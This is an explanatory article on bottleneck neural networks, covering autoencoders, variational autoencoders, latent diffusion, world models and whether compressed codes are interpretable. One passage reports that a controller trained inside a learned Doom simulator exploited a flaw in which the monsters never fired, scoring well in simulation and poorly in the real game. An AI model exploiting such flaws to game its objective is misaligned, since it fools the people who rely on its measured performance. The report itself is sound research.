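# Bottleneck neural networks: low-dimensional middle layers and whether people can understand them

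## What is a bottleneck architecture?

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function and sends the resulting list to the next layer. In a bottleneck architecture, the lists get shorter and then longer. The network takes in something large, such as an image with thousands of pixels, reduces it to a short list in the middle, and produces something large from that list.

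The reducing part is the encoder, the short middle layer is the bottleneck, and the expanding part is the decoder. The bottleneck's values for a particular input are the code for that input. *A Synthetic Pseudo-Autoencoder Invites Examination of Tacit Assumptions in Neural Network Design* (2025) uses "code", "bottleneck" and "latent layer" interchangeably, and many writers call the set of all possible codes the "latent space". It is useful to distinguish the layer from the code because the layer is a fixed part of the network, while the code changes with the input.

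The same paper draws a network with two inputs, one middle value and two outputs, and suggests it as a template for encoding points on a line. Suppose every data point lies on the line y = 2x. The encoder can pass on x alone, and the decoder can return the pair (x, 2x) without losing anything. For a point off the line, such as (1, 5), the decoder would return some point on the line instead. A bottleneck works to the extent that the data have regularities like this one, which are far more complicated in real data. *Reducing the dimensionality of data with neural networks* (2006) described how to train deep networks with a "small central layer", whose codes worked much better than those of principal component analysis, the standard linear method for reducing dimensionality.

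### One galaxy, 32 numbers

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input through a bottleneck. Ting (2025), in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, gives the example of one that compresses images of galaxies. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels, which the network receives as a list of 4,096 brightness values.

The first layer of the encoder turns these 4,096 values into 512, each computed by applying a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of all the pixels. The next layer turns the 512 values into 128, and the last turns those into 32 and sets any negative result to zero. These 32 numbers are called the code. For the elongated galaxy that Ting labels number 151, the largest entries in the code are 2.9 in position 1 and 2.0 in position 16. The decoder then expands the code from 32 values to 128, to 512, and back to 4,096 pixels. The encoder thus computes z = e(x) from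 the image x, and the decoder computes the reconstruction x̂ = d(z).

Training needs a measure of how bad the reconstruction is. Ting subtracts each reconstructed pixel from the original, squares the difference and averages over all the pixels:

loss = (1/4096) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each of the network's 4.3 million parameters would alter this loss, and an optimizer adjusts them all slightly to lower the loss. No one specifies what a galaxy is or what the 32 numbers should mean. Without the narrow middle, the network could copy its input to its output and extract nothing useful.

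Ting trained on 900 images and tracked the loss on 300 others. After one pass through the training images the decoder produced noise around a blob, after five a round source, and after twenty a source with the elongation and tilt of the original. The loss on the 300 images was lowest, at 0.00148, after 75 passes, and Ting kept the weights from that point. The square root of 0.00148, about 0.04, is a typical error per pixel. Pixel values run from 0 to 0.9, but most of each picture is dark sky and the mean value is only 0.065, so the reconstructions are recognizable but not faithful. By Ting's measure, reconstructions of unseen galaxies were a little over half as sharp as the originals. Of the eight images with the largest errors, five showed two or more galaxies close together, and the decoder blurred or missed the fainter ones because the 32 numbers it worked from had little room for more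 than what is typical of a single galaxy.

### Three other designs

Training an ordinary autoencoder doesn't control how its codes are distributed, so 32 numbers picked at random may not decode to anything sensible. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder, which arranges the codes in a known way. For each input, the encoder outputs a list of means μ and a list of standard deviations σ. The network draws random noise ε from a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and sends the decoder the code z = μ + σε. Training lowers the sum of the reconstruction error and a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the standard Gaussian. For one coordinate, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and if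 that holds for every input, the coordinate carries no information about the image. Any coordinate that does carry information adds to the total penalty. Because the penalty keeps the codes close to the standard Gaussian, a person can draw a new code from that distribution and decode it into a new image.

The generative adversarial network, or GAN, has a decoder but no encoder. Its decoder, called the generator, takes a random code and produces an image. *Effect of Input Noise Dimension in GANs* (2020) describes the usual setup, in which the code has few dimensions and comes from a simple distribution, while the output has as many dimensions as the data. Because there is no input image to compare the output to, a second network, the discriminator, supplies the training signal. It receives real and generated images and scores how likely each is to be real. Training adjusts the generator's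 parameters to raise the scores of its own images. According to the overview *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), the generator has no direct access to real images and need not be invertible. A real photograph comes with no code, so anyone who wants to edit it through the generator has to search for a code that reproduces it.

In *U-Net*, Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) designed a network to label every pixel of a microscope image, for instance as cell or background. The network shrinks the image step by step, which lets each value in the middle draw on a wide area, and then enlarges it to full size. Shrinking blurs the exact location of edges, which the task requires, so at each level the network also copies the encoder's values to the decoder, bypassing the middle. Such a path is called a skip connection. On one cell-tracking dataset with 35 partly labeled training images, the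 predicted and true cell areas overlapped by 92 percent, against 83 percent for the runner-up. *U-Net and its variants for Medical Image Segmentation* (2022) describes the U-Net in the same encoder and decoder terms as an autoencoder. The two are similar, but a U-Net's decoder does not depend on the middle alone.

### What "narrow" means

The galaxy autoencoder is narrow in the simplest sense, because its middle layer has only 32 dimensions while its input has 4,096, a ratio of 128 to 1.

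Counting dimensions can mislead, however, because a single number with enough digits can hold a lot of information. An encoder can combine 0.1234 and 0.5678 into 0.15263748 by interleaving their digits, and the decoder can then separate them. The limit on such a code is the number of bits it can carry. At ordinary computer precision, 32 bits per number, the galaxy code takes up 1,024 bits, while a 4,096-pixel image at 8 bits per pixel takes up 32,768, so the ratio drops from 128 to 32. The noise in a variational autoencoder lowers the limit much further. If the codes as a whole follow a standard Gaussian and the noise on each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise obscures the later digits of each value, and a coordinate can carry at most about 3.3 bits. Thirty-two such coordinates carry at most about 106 bits. A designer can also cap the bits directly by making the code a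 choice from a fixed list of symbols. One symbol out of 1,024 carries at most ten bits, however many numbers the network uses to represent it.

The middle of a U-Net has a small spatial grid but many channels, the values stored at each grid position. Each shrinking step halves the height and width of the grid and doubles the number of channels. In the network of Ronneberger and colleagues, a grayscale image of 572 by 572 pixels becomes a grid of 28 by 28 positions with 1,024 channels each. That is about 803,000 values, more than twice the 327,000 pixels in the input, so by a simple count of values the middle is not a bottleneck. Many diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step, contain a U-Net. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (Schaerf, 2025) describes the middle of such a model as something like 64 vectors on an 8 by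 8 grid, where the top-left vector mostly holds information about the top left of the picture. The "bottleneck" of a diffusion model is therefore very different from the 32-number code of an autoencoder.

### Sliders and weights

People sometimes speak of editing a bottleneck's parameters, and the phrase covers two operations.

One method, an activation edit, changes the code for a single input and decodes the result. Activations are the values that pass through a layer for one input, and the network itself stays the same. Ting multiplied each of the two largest values in the code for galaxy 151 by 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, leaving the other 31 values unchanged each time. The length, width and brightness of the decoded galaxy changed, as did the background level, but the galaxy stayed recognizable throughout. An activation edit can also change many values together in fixed proportions by adding a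 vector, called a direction, to the code.

The other operation, a weight edit, changes the learned parameters around the bottleneck. Schaerf notes that the weights stay the same from one generated image to the next, while the activations depend on both the weights and the particular input. In the galaxy network, the two kinds of edit can produce the same picture. The first layer of the decoder multiplies each code value by its own column of 128 weights, so doubling code value 1 for galaxy 151 has exactly the same effect on that galaxy as doubling the column for value 1. But changing the code value affects only galaxy 151, while changing the weights alters every later galaxy whose first code value is above zero. An activation edit therefore suits an adjustment to one image, and a weight edit suits a lasting change in what the network does, though it requires a much wider check for side effects.

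### Readable, steerable, complete

Enthusiasm for bottlenecks tends to run several claims together, and it is worth having a separate test for each.

- A code is **readable** if a person can say what a value stands for and predict when it will occur.
- A code is **steerable** if changing a value changes the output in the way the person expected, and changes little else.
- A code is **complete** if it determines the output, with no information reaching the decoder by another route.

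These can come apart even in a toy case. Suppose a network handles pictures of a gray square on a black background, and the pictures differ only in the width of the square and its brightness. A code that consists of the width and the brightness passes all the tests. Now let the code hold three values, p, q and the brightness. The decoder draws a square of width p + q, and the encoder splits the width between p and q differently for every picture. Raising p by one makes the square one pixel wider and does nothing else, so the code is steerable, and it is complete as well. But p = 3 could belong to a square of almost any width, and a person who looks at p learns next to nothing. (Anyone who knew the rule could add p and q. A trained network does not come with its rules written out.)

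It is just as easy to build a network whose code people can read but not use to control the output. For example, suppose the network that encodes width and brightness also has a skip connection that carries the outline of the original square to the decoder. A person can still read the width from the code, but changing it may have no effect on the output because the decoder can take the width from the skip connection instead.

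Ting's galaxy code is complete by design because the decoder receives nothing else. The evidence on steering the output comes from two sliders on one galaxy. Moving them changed the output smoothly, but nobody had predicted the changes, and the background changed along with the galaxy. Ting warns that the code's values come from the optimization and need not match any physical property of a galaxy, so people may not be able to read them.

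Completeness is the easiest of the tests to take for granted. Schaerf argues that the popular idea of latent space comes from GANs and variational autoencoders, where a compact code determines the whole image, up to some noise. People then applied the same idea to diffusion models, where it no longer holds because skip connections carry information around the middle. In her experiments, no single layer of a diffusion model accounted for the entire output. Edits to the middle of a U-Net can still change an image in orderly ways, but inspecting the middle alone would miss part of what the decoder receives.

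People hope that a bottleneck layer will be the easiest place to inspect and control a network, because it has few values and everything passes through it. The galaxy autoencoder computes 1,312 internal values for each image, but 32 of them determine the decoder's output, so someone who understood those 32 could ignore the rest. The architecture alone guarantees only that the bottleneck contains all the information the decoder receives about the image, and only if no skip connection bypasses it. The reconstruction loss doesn't favor values that represent something a person would recognize, or values that each change one feature of the image at a time. Such values might emerge from training anyway, or designers might have to impose them, as they do in concept bottleneck models, which tie each value to a concept people have already named.

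## Does a narrow middle layer make a network easier to train?

"Easier to train" can mean that a network has fewer weights to learn, that the optimizer finds good weights more reliably, or that training takes less computing. A narrow middle layer reduces the number of weights, though often by less than one might expect. It does not by itself make the optimizer more reliable. The large measured savings in computing are mostly in training a second network, which learns from the codes after the encoder and decoder have been trained.

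### Fewer weights, fewer functions

A layer that maps 10,000 values to 10,000 values, with every output depending on every input, needs 10,000 × 10,000 weights, or 100 million. If the values instead pass through a middle layer of 32, the network needs 320,000 weights into that layer and 320,000 out of it. The total is 640,000, about 156 times fewer. Each training step then takes less arithmetic and memory, and there are fewer weights to estimate from a limited dataset.

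In exchange, the network can no longer compute most of the functions it could compute without the narrow layer. If both steps are linear, the whole map is a product W = AB, where B has 32 rows and A has 32 columns. This product has rank at most 32, so all its outputs lie in a flat subspace of at most 32 dimensions within the 10,000-dimensional output space. The network therefore can't copy 10,000 independent values, reverse their order or double each of them. Nonlinear layers on either side can bend the subspace into a curved surface, but the surface still has at most 32 dimensions, and any two inputs with the same code produce the same output.

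In a real autoencoder, most of the weights are far from the middle layer. In Ting's galaxy network, the two layers next to the pixels hold about 4.2 million of the 4.3 million parameters, while the layers leading into and out of the 32-value code together have 8,192 weights. Halving the code to 16 values would save 4,096 weights, about 0.1% of the total. Saving parameters is a good reason to shrink the layers early, but it hardly helps a designer choose between 32 values and 64.

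### Thousands of errors per example

An autoencoder needs no labels, because the input is also the correct output. Baldi and Hornik (1989) described this in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* as a simple trick to avoid the need for a teacher. Each image also provides much more feedback than a class label would. A label that assigns an image to one of ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits, whereas each galaxy image gives Ting's network 4,096 pixel errors. His 900 training images supplied about 3.7 million pixel targets, although neighboring pixels are similar, so these targets are far from independent.

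This advantage comes from the wide output, and a network with a wide middle would have it too. The narrow layer prevents the network from copying its input, but it also restricts the feedback that the encoder gets. Backpropagation works from the output toward the input, so for each galaxy it condenses the 4,096 pixel errors into 32 numbers before it reaches the encoder. Each number measures how the loss would change if one of the 32 code values changed. The encoder's weights adjust using no other information about the errors.

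### An 867-parameter driver

The narrow code more clearly helps models that learn from it afterwards. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built a system that plays a car-racing game from the screen image. The game rewards covering the tiles of a randomly generated track quickly, and it counts as solved at an average score of 900 over 100 tracks. Each frame is reduced to 64 by 64 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers.

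They first recorded 10,000 drives with random actions and trained a variational autoencoder with about 4.3 million parameters to compress each frame into a code of 32 numbers. They then trained a second network, the memory, with about 422,000 parameters. It predicts a probability distribution for the next code from the current code, the action just taken and its own internal state of 256 values. Neither network received any information about the score. Each took less than an hour to train on one graphics processor.

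Only the last part, the controller, learns from the score. It sets the steering, accelerator and brake using weighted sums of the 32 code values and the 256 memory values, so it has 3 × (32 + 256) weights and 3 constants, or 867 parameters. Because the score arrives only after a whole drive, it is hard to tell which weights helped, and harder when there are more of them. The controller is small enough that Ha and Schmidhuber could train it with an evolution strategy, which tries 64 versions of the controller, scores each on 16 drives and generates the next 64 close to the better ones. This method works for up to a few thousand parameters, and the encoder has too many.

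The full system averaged 906, compared with 838 for the best earlier score on the public leaderboard. A controller that received only the 32-number code averaged 632. It wobbled and missed sharp corners because the code for a single frame has little predictive power. Adding a hidden layer to that controller raised its average to 788. The full system's controller used 288 values, most of them from outside the image bottleneck. The compact code made a tiny controller possible, but the successful one still needed about 1.8 million drives to pass 900 (1,800 generations of 1,024 drives each).

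Because the autoencoder was trained without the game score, its training did not favor the details that mattered for driving. Ha and Schmidhuber report that it failed to reproduce some road tiles in the racing game, yet reproduced the unimportant brick pattern on the walls in Doom. They suggest training it together with a memory that predicts rewards, though it would then have to be retrained for each new task.

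In the Doom experiment, the controller trained entirely inside the memory's predictions, without seeing the real game. When the predictions had too little randomness, it survived for an average of 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 time steps in the simulated game but only 193 in the real one, slightly worse than random play at 210. It had exploited a simulation in which the monsters never fired. With more randomness, it averaged 918 steps in simulation and 1,092 in the real game, well above the required 750. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this hazard as optimizing against the quirks of a neural network.

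Later systems mostly changed how the parts learn. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) contrasts Ha and Schmidhuber's stage-by-stage procedure with end-to-end training, in which all the parts learn together. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the Dreamer family of systems trains vision and memory as one model, and a "value-aware" family replaces the memory's original training loss. *Dream to Explore* (2021) credits DreamerV2 with human-level play on Atari games. Even the racing game did not require a separate compression stage. *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models* (2019) reports that a genetic algorithm reached a comparable score without training the vision part as an autoencoder, and that similar scenes still ended up with similar codes because this helped with the driving.

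### What latent diffusion saves

Image generation offers better measurements. Running a diffusion model's hundreds of steps at full resolution takes more memory and computing than ordinary hardware can easily provide, according to *Generative Models* (2026). In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) trained an autoencoder, then ran the whole diffusion process on its compressed codes. The decoder turns the finished code into an image in a single pass.

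On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the diffusion model that worked on compressed images took 271 V100-days to train, and its autoencoder took another 29. A V100-day is one day of computing on one Nvidia V100 processor. A leading diffusion model that worked directly on pixels took 916 V100-days. The two produced images of similar quality, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower scores are better, and the compressed model scored 10.56 while the pixel model scored 10.94. The compressed model also generated 0.7 images per second, compared with 0.12 for the pixel model.

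So the total compute fell by about two thirds, but not all of that is due to compression. The pixel model came from another team and had 554 million parameters, while the compressed one had 400 million, and Rombach and colleagues had to convert between two types of processor to compare the compute used. Their test on inpainting, which means filling in missing parts of a picture, is a cleaner comparison because they kept the number of parameters the same. Working on codes made training and generation at least 2.7 times faster. After six passes through the data, it also gave better images, with an FID of about 15 to 16 compared with 24.7 for the pixel model.

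They also varied the amount of compression while keeping the parameters, training steps and hardware fixed. In these models the decoder rounds the values at each grid position to the nearest entry in a fixed list, which sets a calculable limit on how much information a code can pass on.

| Reduction per side | Code (grid × channels) | Values | Maximum bits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 256 × 256 × 3 | 196,608 | No autoencoder | Slow progress |
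| 4 | 64 × 64 × 3 | 12,288 | 53,248 | Good |
| 8 | 32 × 32 × 4 | 4,096 | 14,336 | Good |
| 16 | 16 × 16 × 8 | 2,048 | 3,584 | Good |
| 32 | 8 × 8 × 32 | 2,048 | 896 | Quality stalls early |

The last two codes have the same number of values, but training stalled only on the smaller grid. That grid can pass on only a quarter as many bits, and Rombach and colleagues blame the failure on information lost in the autoencoder. They warn that even at the mildest useful setting, the autoencoder's errors could limit performance on tasks that need pixel-level accuracy.

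### Does the optimizer have an easier job?

None of this settles whether a narrow layer helps an optimizer find good weights. An optimizer that only moves downhill can get stuck in a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss although a better setting exists elsewhere. Baldi and Hornik proved that this cannot happen in a linear autoencoder with one middle layer. Its loss, summed over the training examples, is

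E(A, B) = Σₜ ‖xₜ − ABxₜ‖²

The encoder is B and the decoder is A. For any invertible matrix C, replacing A by AC and B by C⁻¹B leaves the output unchanged, so there are always many equivalent solutions. Apart from that, the loss has a single minimum. At every other point where the slope is zero, at least one direction leads further down, which makes the point a saddle. (The minimum fixes the subspace that the code describes but not the coordinates within it, which will matter for anyone trying to read the code.)

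Suppose the data have three independent coordinates with variances 4, 2 and 1, and the middle layer has one unit. Keeping only the first coordinate gives the minimum average loss, 2 + 1 = 3. Keeping only the second gives 4 + 1 = 5. The slope is also zero there, but tilting the kept direction slightly toward the first coordinate lowers the loss, so an optimizer can move away from that point. The slope is zero again when the layer keeps only the third coordinate, for a loss of 6, or nothing, for a loss of 7, and in both cases a small change can lower the loss.

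Larger networks have more saddles. *Numerically Recovering the Critical Points of a Deep Linear Autoencoder* (2019) uses a network with 16 inputs and four middle units. There are 1,820 ways to choose four of 16 directions, and all but one give a saddle. In a companion paper, Baldi warned that saddles could slow gradient descent, and that those with lower loss are harder to escape because fewer directions lead down from them. He and Hornik thought that getting stuck was unlikely in practice, since people usually compute each step from a few examples and so do not follow the exact slope.

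This theorem doesn't show that a narrow middle layer makes training easier, because it applies equally when the middle layer is as wide as the input. Kawaguchi, in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, later proved that linear networks of any depth, with layers of any width, have no bad local minima, although those with more than three layers can have saddles where the loss does not curve downward in any direction. Linearity rules out the bad minima, but practical autoencoders are nonlinear, and Baldi and Hornik left that case open.

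### Narrow middles that nobody asked for

Training can also produce a bottleneck in a network whose layers are all wide. Networks are often trained with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) shows that, in a linear autoencoder with this penalty, no solution uses a direction along which the data vary too little relative to the penalty's strength. A middle layer with 32 units may then use fewer than 32 dimensions.

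Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, found a related effect in deep nonlinear networks. He defines the bottleneck rank of a function as the smallest number k such that the function splits into two stages with only k values passing between them. Carrying k values unchanged through one layer takes k weights of size 1, which add k to the network's sum of squared weights. Over 100 layers, carrying five values adds about 500 and carrying two adds about 200, while compressing the input at the start and expanding it at the end adds a fixed amount. A penalty on squared weights therefore favors early compression and late expansion more strongly in deeper networks. Jacot proved that the smallest sum of squared weights needed to represent a function, divided by the depth, tends to a limit that is at most the bottleneck rank and at least the Jacobian rank, which is the largest number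 of independent directions in which the output can move when the input changes slightly. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) proves similar bounds for infinitely deep networks with skip connections.

This tendency can push the rank too low. A network can always fit a finite training set using only one value, by projecting the inputs onto a line on which no two of them coincide and then mapping each point to its correct output. In a very deep network, the penalty favors something close to this solution even if the true function needs five values. Jacot argues that the best solution has the right rank at a range of intermediate depths, and that this range grows with the amount of data.

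His theorems describe the best possible weights, but don't show whether an optimizer will find them. They also assume wide layers. Nothing in the theory suggests that starting with narrow layers makes training easier, so a designer could reasonably conclude that the layers should stay wide and the penalty should be used to reduce the dimension of the representation.

### Where the bottleneck gets in the way

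Deep autoencoders were hard to train for years, even with a narrow middle layer. With large starting weights, the optimizer tended to settle in poor local minima. With small ones, the error signal almost vanished before it reached the early layers. In *Reducing the dimensionality of data with neural networks*, Hinton and Salakhutdinov addressed this with pretraining. They trained the layers one pair at a time, stacked them, and then trained the whole network with backpropagation. Better scaling of the random starting weights, units that set negative values to zero, and improved optimizers have since made pretraining unnecessary for most purposes. Ting, for example, trained all the layers of his galaxy network together. The difficulty came mainly from depth, which affects wide networks too.

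In machine translation the narrow layer itself was the likely culprit. Early neural translators encoded a whole sentence as one vector of fixed length, from which the decoder wrote the translation. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, conjectured that this vector was holding the systems back. They had the encoder keep a separate vector hⱼ for each word j of the source. Before writing word i of the translation, the decoder scores all of these vectors for relevance, turns the scores into weights αᵢⱼ that sum to one, and takes the average

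cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ

This mechanism, called attention, lets the amount of stored information grow with the length of the sentence. When both systems were trained on English-to-French translation with sentences of up to 50 words, the fixed-vector system scored 17.82 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100, and the one with attention scored 26.75. A version with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, which was still higher than the fixed-vector system's score.

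Bahdanau and colleagues also made other changes, including an encoder that reads the sentence in both directions, so the gap does not measure the effect of the bottleneck alone. The fixed-vector system got much worse as sentences grew longer, while the attention system trained on sentences of up to 50 words did not deteriorate even at 50 words or more. This difference is stronger evidence about the bottleneck, because it is what one would expect if the vector couldn't hold all the information in a long sentence.

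Variational autoencoders have a different problem. The network leaves capacity in the bottleneck unused because the loss includes a penalty on coordinates that carry information. A coordinate that carries the 3.3 bits calculated earlier adds an average of about 2.3 units to the loss per input, so using it lowers the total only if it improves the reconstruction by more than that. A powerful decoder, such as one that predicts each word of a text from the words before it, may do nearly as well without the code. Training then drives the penalty to zero, and the code becomes pure noise. This failure is called posterior collapse, because "posterior" is the technical name for the encoder's distribution. One way to avoid it is to shrink the penalty. Rombach and colleagues multiplied the penalty by about one millionth in the autoencoders that used it, which nearly eliminates it, though their stated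 reason was to get faithful reconstructions.

*RecTok* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct recent evidence against a narrow middle layer. It varied the number of channels at each grid position of an image code. Increasing the number from 16 to 32, 64 and 128 improved the FID of generated images from 2.75 to 2.64, 2.57 and 2.27. Reconstructions also improved, and a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying an image's contents from its code rose from 24 to 55 percent. The extra channels added almost no computation, because they changed only the last layer of the encoder and the first layer after it.

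Earlier attempts to widen such codes had generally made the generated images worse. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the noise that a diffusion model adds during training, which in older systems made the contents of the codes much harder to identify. They trained their encoder so that even a noisy code would predict the features computed by a large, already trained vision model. Their result depends on that vision model, so it doesn't show that wider codes are better for an autoencoder trained on pixels alone. But it suggests that narrow codes were partly a workaround for badly organized codes.

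### When to squeeze

A narrow middle layer helps when the data vary in fewer ways than its code can represent and when a model that needs a lot of computation or is hard to train will run on that code many times. Racing-game frames and photographs meet these conditions reasonably well. The controller for the racing game could be tiny, and the diffusion model for photographs processed 12,288 values at each step instead of 196,608. Long sentences do not meet them, because the amount to remember grows while the vector stays the same size. A narrow layer also hurts when the lost detail matters to the task, as the road tiles did, or when a training penalty on information lets the network reach a lower loss by ignoring the code.

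The useful width also depends on what else shapes the code during training, as the results with the pretrained vision model show. The codes that reduced the computation needed for image generation are narrow only compared with pixels. They still contain thousands of values, far too many for a person to inspect one by one, so a width chosen to save computation may do little to help someone understand the network.

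## Does compression alone produce meaningful coordinates?

Compression alone does not produce meaningful coordinates. Training an autoencoder to reconstruct its input determines what information gets through the bottleneck, but not how that information is divided among the code's values. People may therefore be unable to interpret even a code of two numbers.

Take images of 10,000 pixels in which every pixel in the left half has brightness a and every pixel in the right half has brightness b, both measured relative to an average gray. The two vary independently. A linear autoencoder with two middle units can reconstruct these images perfectly with the code (a, b), but it can do so equally well with the code

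u = (a + b)/√2, v = (a − b)/√2

because the decoder can recover a as (u + v)/√2 and b as (u − v)/√2. For an image with a = 1 and b = 3, the first code is (1, 3) and the second is (2.83, −1.41). Raising the first value of (a, b) by 1 brightens the left half and leaves the right half alone. Raising u by 1 brightens both halves by 0.71.

The coordinates u and v are also good descriptions of the images, since u is the overall brightness and v is the contrast between the halves. This counts against the idea that the images have one correct set of factors. But most rotations don't give coordinates as easy to describe as the 45-degree rotation does. Rotating the axes by 20 degrees still allows perfect reconstruction, but it gives a coordinate equal to 0.94a + 0.34b, which has no common name.

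Every autoencoder has the freedom that Baldi and Hornik found in linear ones. Let E be the encoder, D the decoder and R any invertible function from codes to codes. Replace the encoder by R∘E, which applies R after encoding, and the decoder by D∘R⁻¹, which undoes R before decoding. The output is

D(R⁻¹(R(E(x)))) = D(E(x))

so it hasn't changed, and neither has the reconstruction loss. R can rotate the code, stretch it or bend it, as long as the two networks are flexible enough to compute the new functions. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, because the data and the loss do not identify a single answer. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, give the example of a code for faces whose values are the angle of the head, the brightness of the skin and the length of the hair. After a rotation, the first value becomes 0.75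 times the angle plus 0.25 times the skin brightness plus 0.61 times the hair length. The code is as complete as before, but its separate values no longer mean anything to a person.

### What principal component analysis adds

Principal component analysis (PCA) does determine particular axes. The first is the direction in which the data vary most, the second is the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Suppose that in the two-halves images *a* has variance 4 and *b* has variance 1. A coordinate at angle θ to the *a*-axis then has variance 4cos²θ + sin²θ, which is largest at θ = 0, so the first PCA axis is *a* and the second is *b*. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) states that the solution is unique up to the signs of the directions when the variances are positive and distinct.

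If a and b both have variance 1, the formula becomes cos²θ + sin²θ, which is 1 at every angle. PCA then has no basis for choosing, and the axes it returns depend on details of the software. Unequal variances don't always save it either. Suppose that one lamp lights the whole picture and another lights only the right half. The two lamps change the image in overlapping ways, so no pair of perpendicular directions can match them both. (PCA directions can still be handy for editing, and people use them that way in image generators.)

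An ordinary penalty on squared weights brings a linear autoencoder closer to PCA. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* shows that the penalty rules out stretched codes and leaves only rotations and reflections. A person can then calculate the principal directions from the decoder's weights, although the code's own coordinates may still be rotated. Earlier work had claimed that trained linear autoencoders reveal these directions by themselves, but its training code included the penalty. Penalizing each middle unit by a different amount removes the remaining rotations, but according to *PCAE* (2026), this and similar schemes do not extend to nonlinear autoencoders.

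### An accident in variational autoencoders

For a few years, variational autoencoders seemed to get around the problem. Trained on pictures without labels, some of them produced codes in which one value controlled, say, the direction a face was looking and little else. Researchers call a code disentangled if each coordinate tracks one factor of variation in this way. The best-known design was the β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017. Its loss for one image is

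‖x − d(z)‖² + β Σⱼ ½(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The sum is the penalty described earlier for an ordinary variational autoencoder. In that penalty, μⱼ² keeps the code values near zero, and the terms in σⱼ discourage precision, since −ln σⱼ² grows as the noise on coordinate j shrinks. The factor β sets the weight of the penalty, and β = 1 gives the ordinary loss. With β = 4, a coordinate carrying 3.3 bits adds about 9.2 to the loss on average instead of 2.3, so fewer precise coordinates reduce the reconstruction error enough to offset their penalty.

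In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), Burgess, Higgins and colleagues proposed starting with a very small information capacity and raising it during training. The encoder can then learn to encode one factor at a time, beginning with the one that most reduces reconstruction error.

Nothing in the formula obviously favors readable axes. A standard Gaussian is the same in every direction, and Rolínek and colleagues proved that rotating the code does not change the value of the ideal version of the objective. They traced the alignment to a shortcut used in practice, where the encoder outputs one σ for each coordinate and so can only add noise that is independent across coordinates. They assume that designers adopted this restriction for computational convenience, which is why their title includes "by accident".

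The two-halves images with variances 4 and 1 show how the shortcut works. The penalty keeps each code value at a variance of about 1, so the decoder multiplies the first value by 2 to get a and the second by 1 to get b. Counting one pixel from each half, the noise adds an average squared error of

4σ₁² + σ₂²

When the noise is small, the penalty for precision depends almost entirely on the product σ₁σ₂. If that product is fixed at 0.01, the lowest error is 0.04, which the network reaches by putting more of the noise on the value that matters less (σ₁² = 0.005 and σ₂² = 0.02). If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, the two values matter equally, and the error is 2.5(σ₁² + σ₂²), which is at least 0.05 for the same penalty. Training therefore favors the original axes. If a and b have the same variance, the error is the same at every angle, so training doesn't favor any particular axes.

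Rolínek and colleagues tested this on dSprites, a set of small pictures of simple shapes that vary in position, size, orientation and type. Their score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much better the best code value predicts a factor than the second-best value does. The β-VAE averaged 0.33, the ordinary variational autoencoder 0.21 and a plain autoencoder 0.09. When they trained a β-VAE that could correlate its noise across coordinates, the score fell to 0.12. This drop after removing the noise restriction is good evidence for the explanation. But even the best average was far from 1, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a readable code.

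They also tested the β-VAE on simple data made from two factors. It scored 0.51 when the factors had equal variance, 0.76 when one factor's scale was 1.2 times the other's, and 0.98 when it was 1.5 times the other's. With equal variance, different training runs settled on different rotations.

The success of these networks depended on the data. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) argued that the factors in the standard test datasets happen to line up with the directions of greatest local variance (the variance among similar images). They altered every image slightly to disturb this pattern while preserving all the factors. The leading methods based on variational autoencoders then failed to disentangle the factors. A different kind of method, which uses the order of images in time, did as well as before.

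### Twelve thousand models

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no loss function can find the right axes in every dataset without further assumptions. For any list z of two or more independent factors, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. An image generator driven by z and a suitably adjusted one driven by f(z) produce the same images with the same frequencies. A code that disentangles z must therefore entangle f(z), and nothing in the images shows which set of factors is the real one.

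For Gaussian factors, f can be a rotation. Other factors have to be converted to Gaussians first. For example, if a and b are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, f can convert each to the value at the same percentile of a standard Gaussian, rotate the pair by 45 degrees as before, and convert back. The pair (0.50, 0.84) becomes (0, 1), then (0.71, −0.71), and finally (0.76, 0.24). Raising only a, from 0.50 to 0.84, moves the output to (0.92, 0.50), so both new coordinates change, even though they are also independent and uniform. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with infinitely many samples, so more data can't help.

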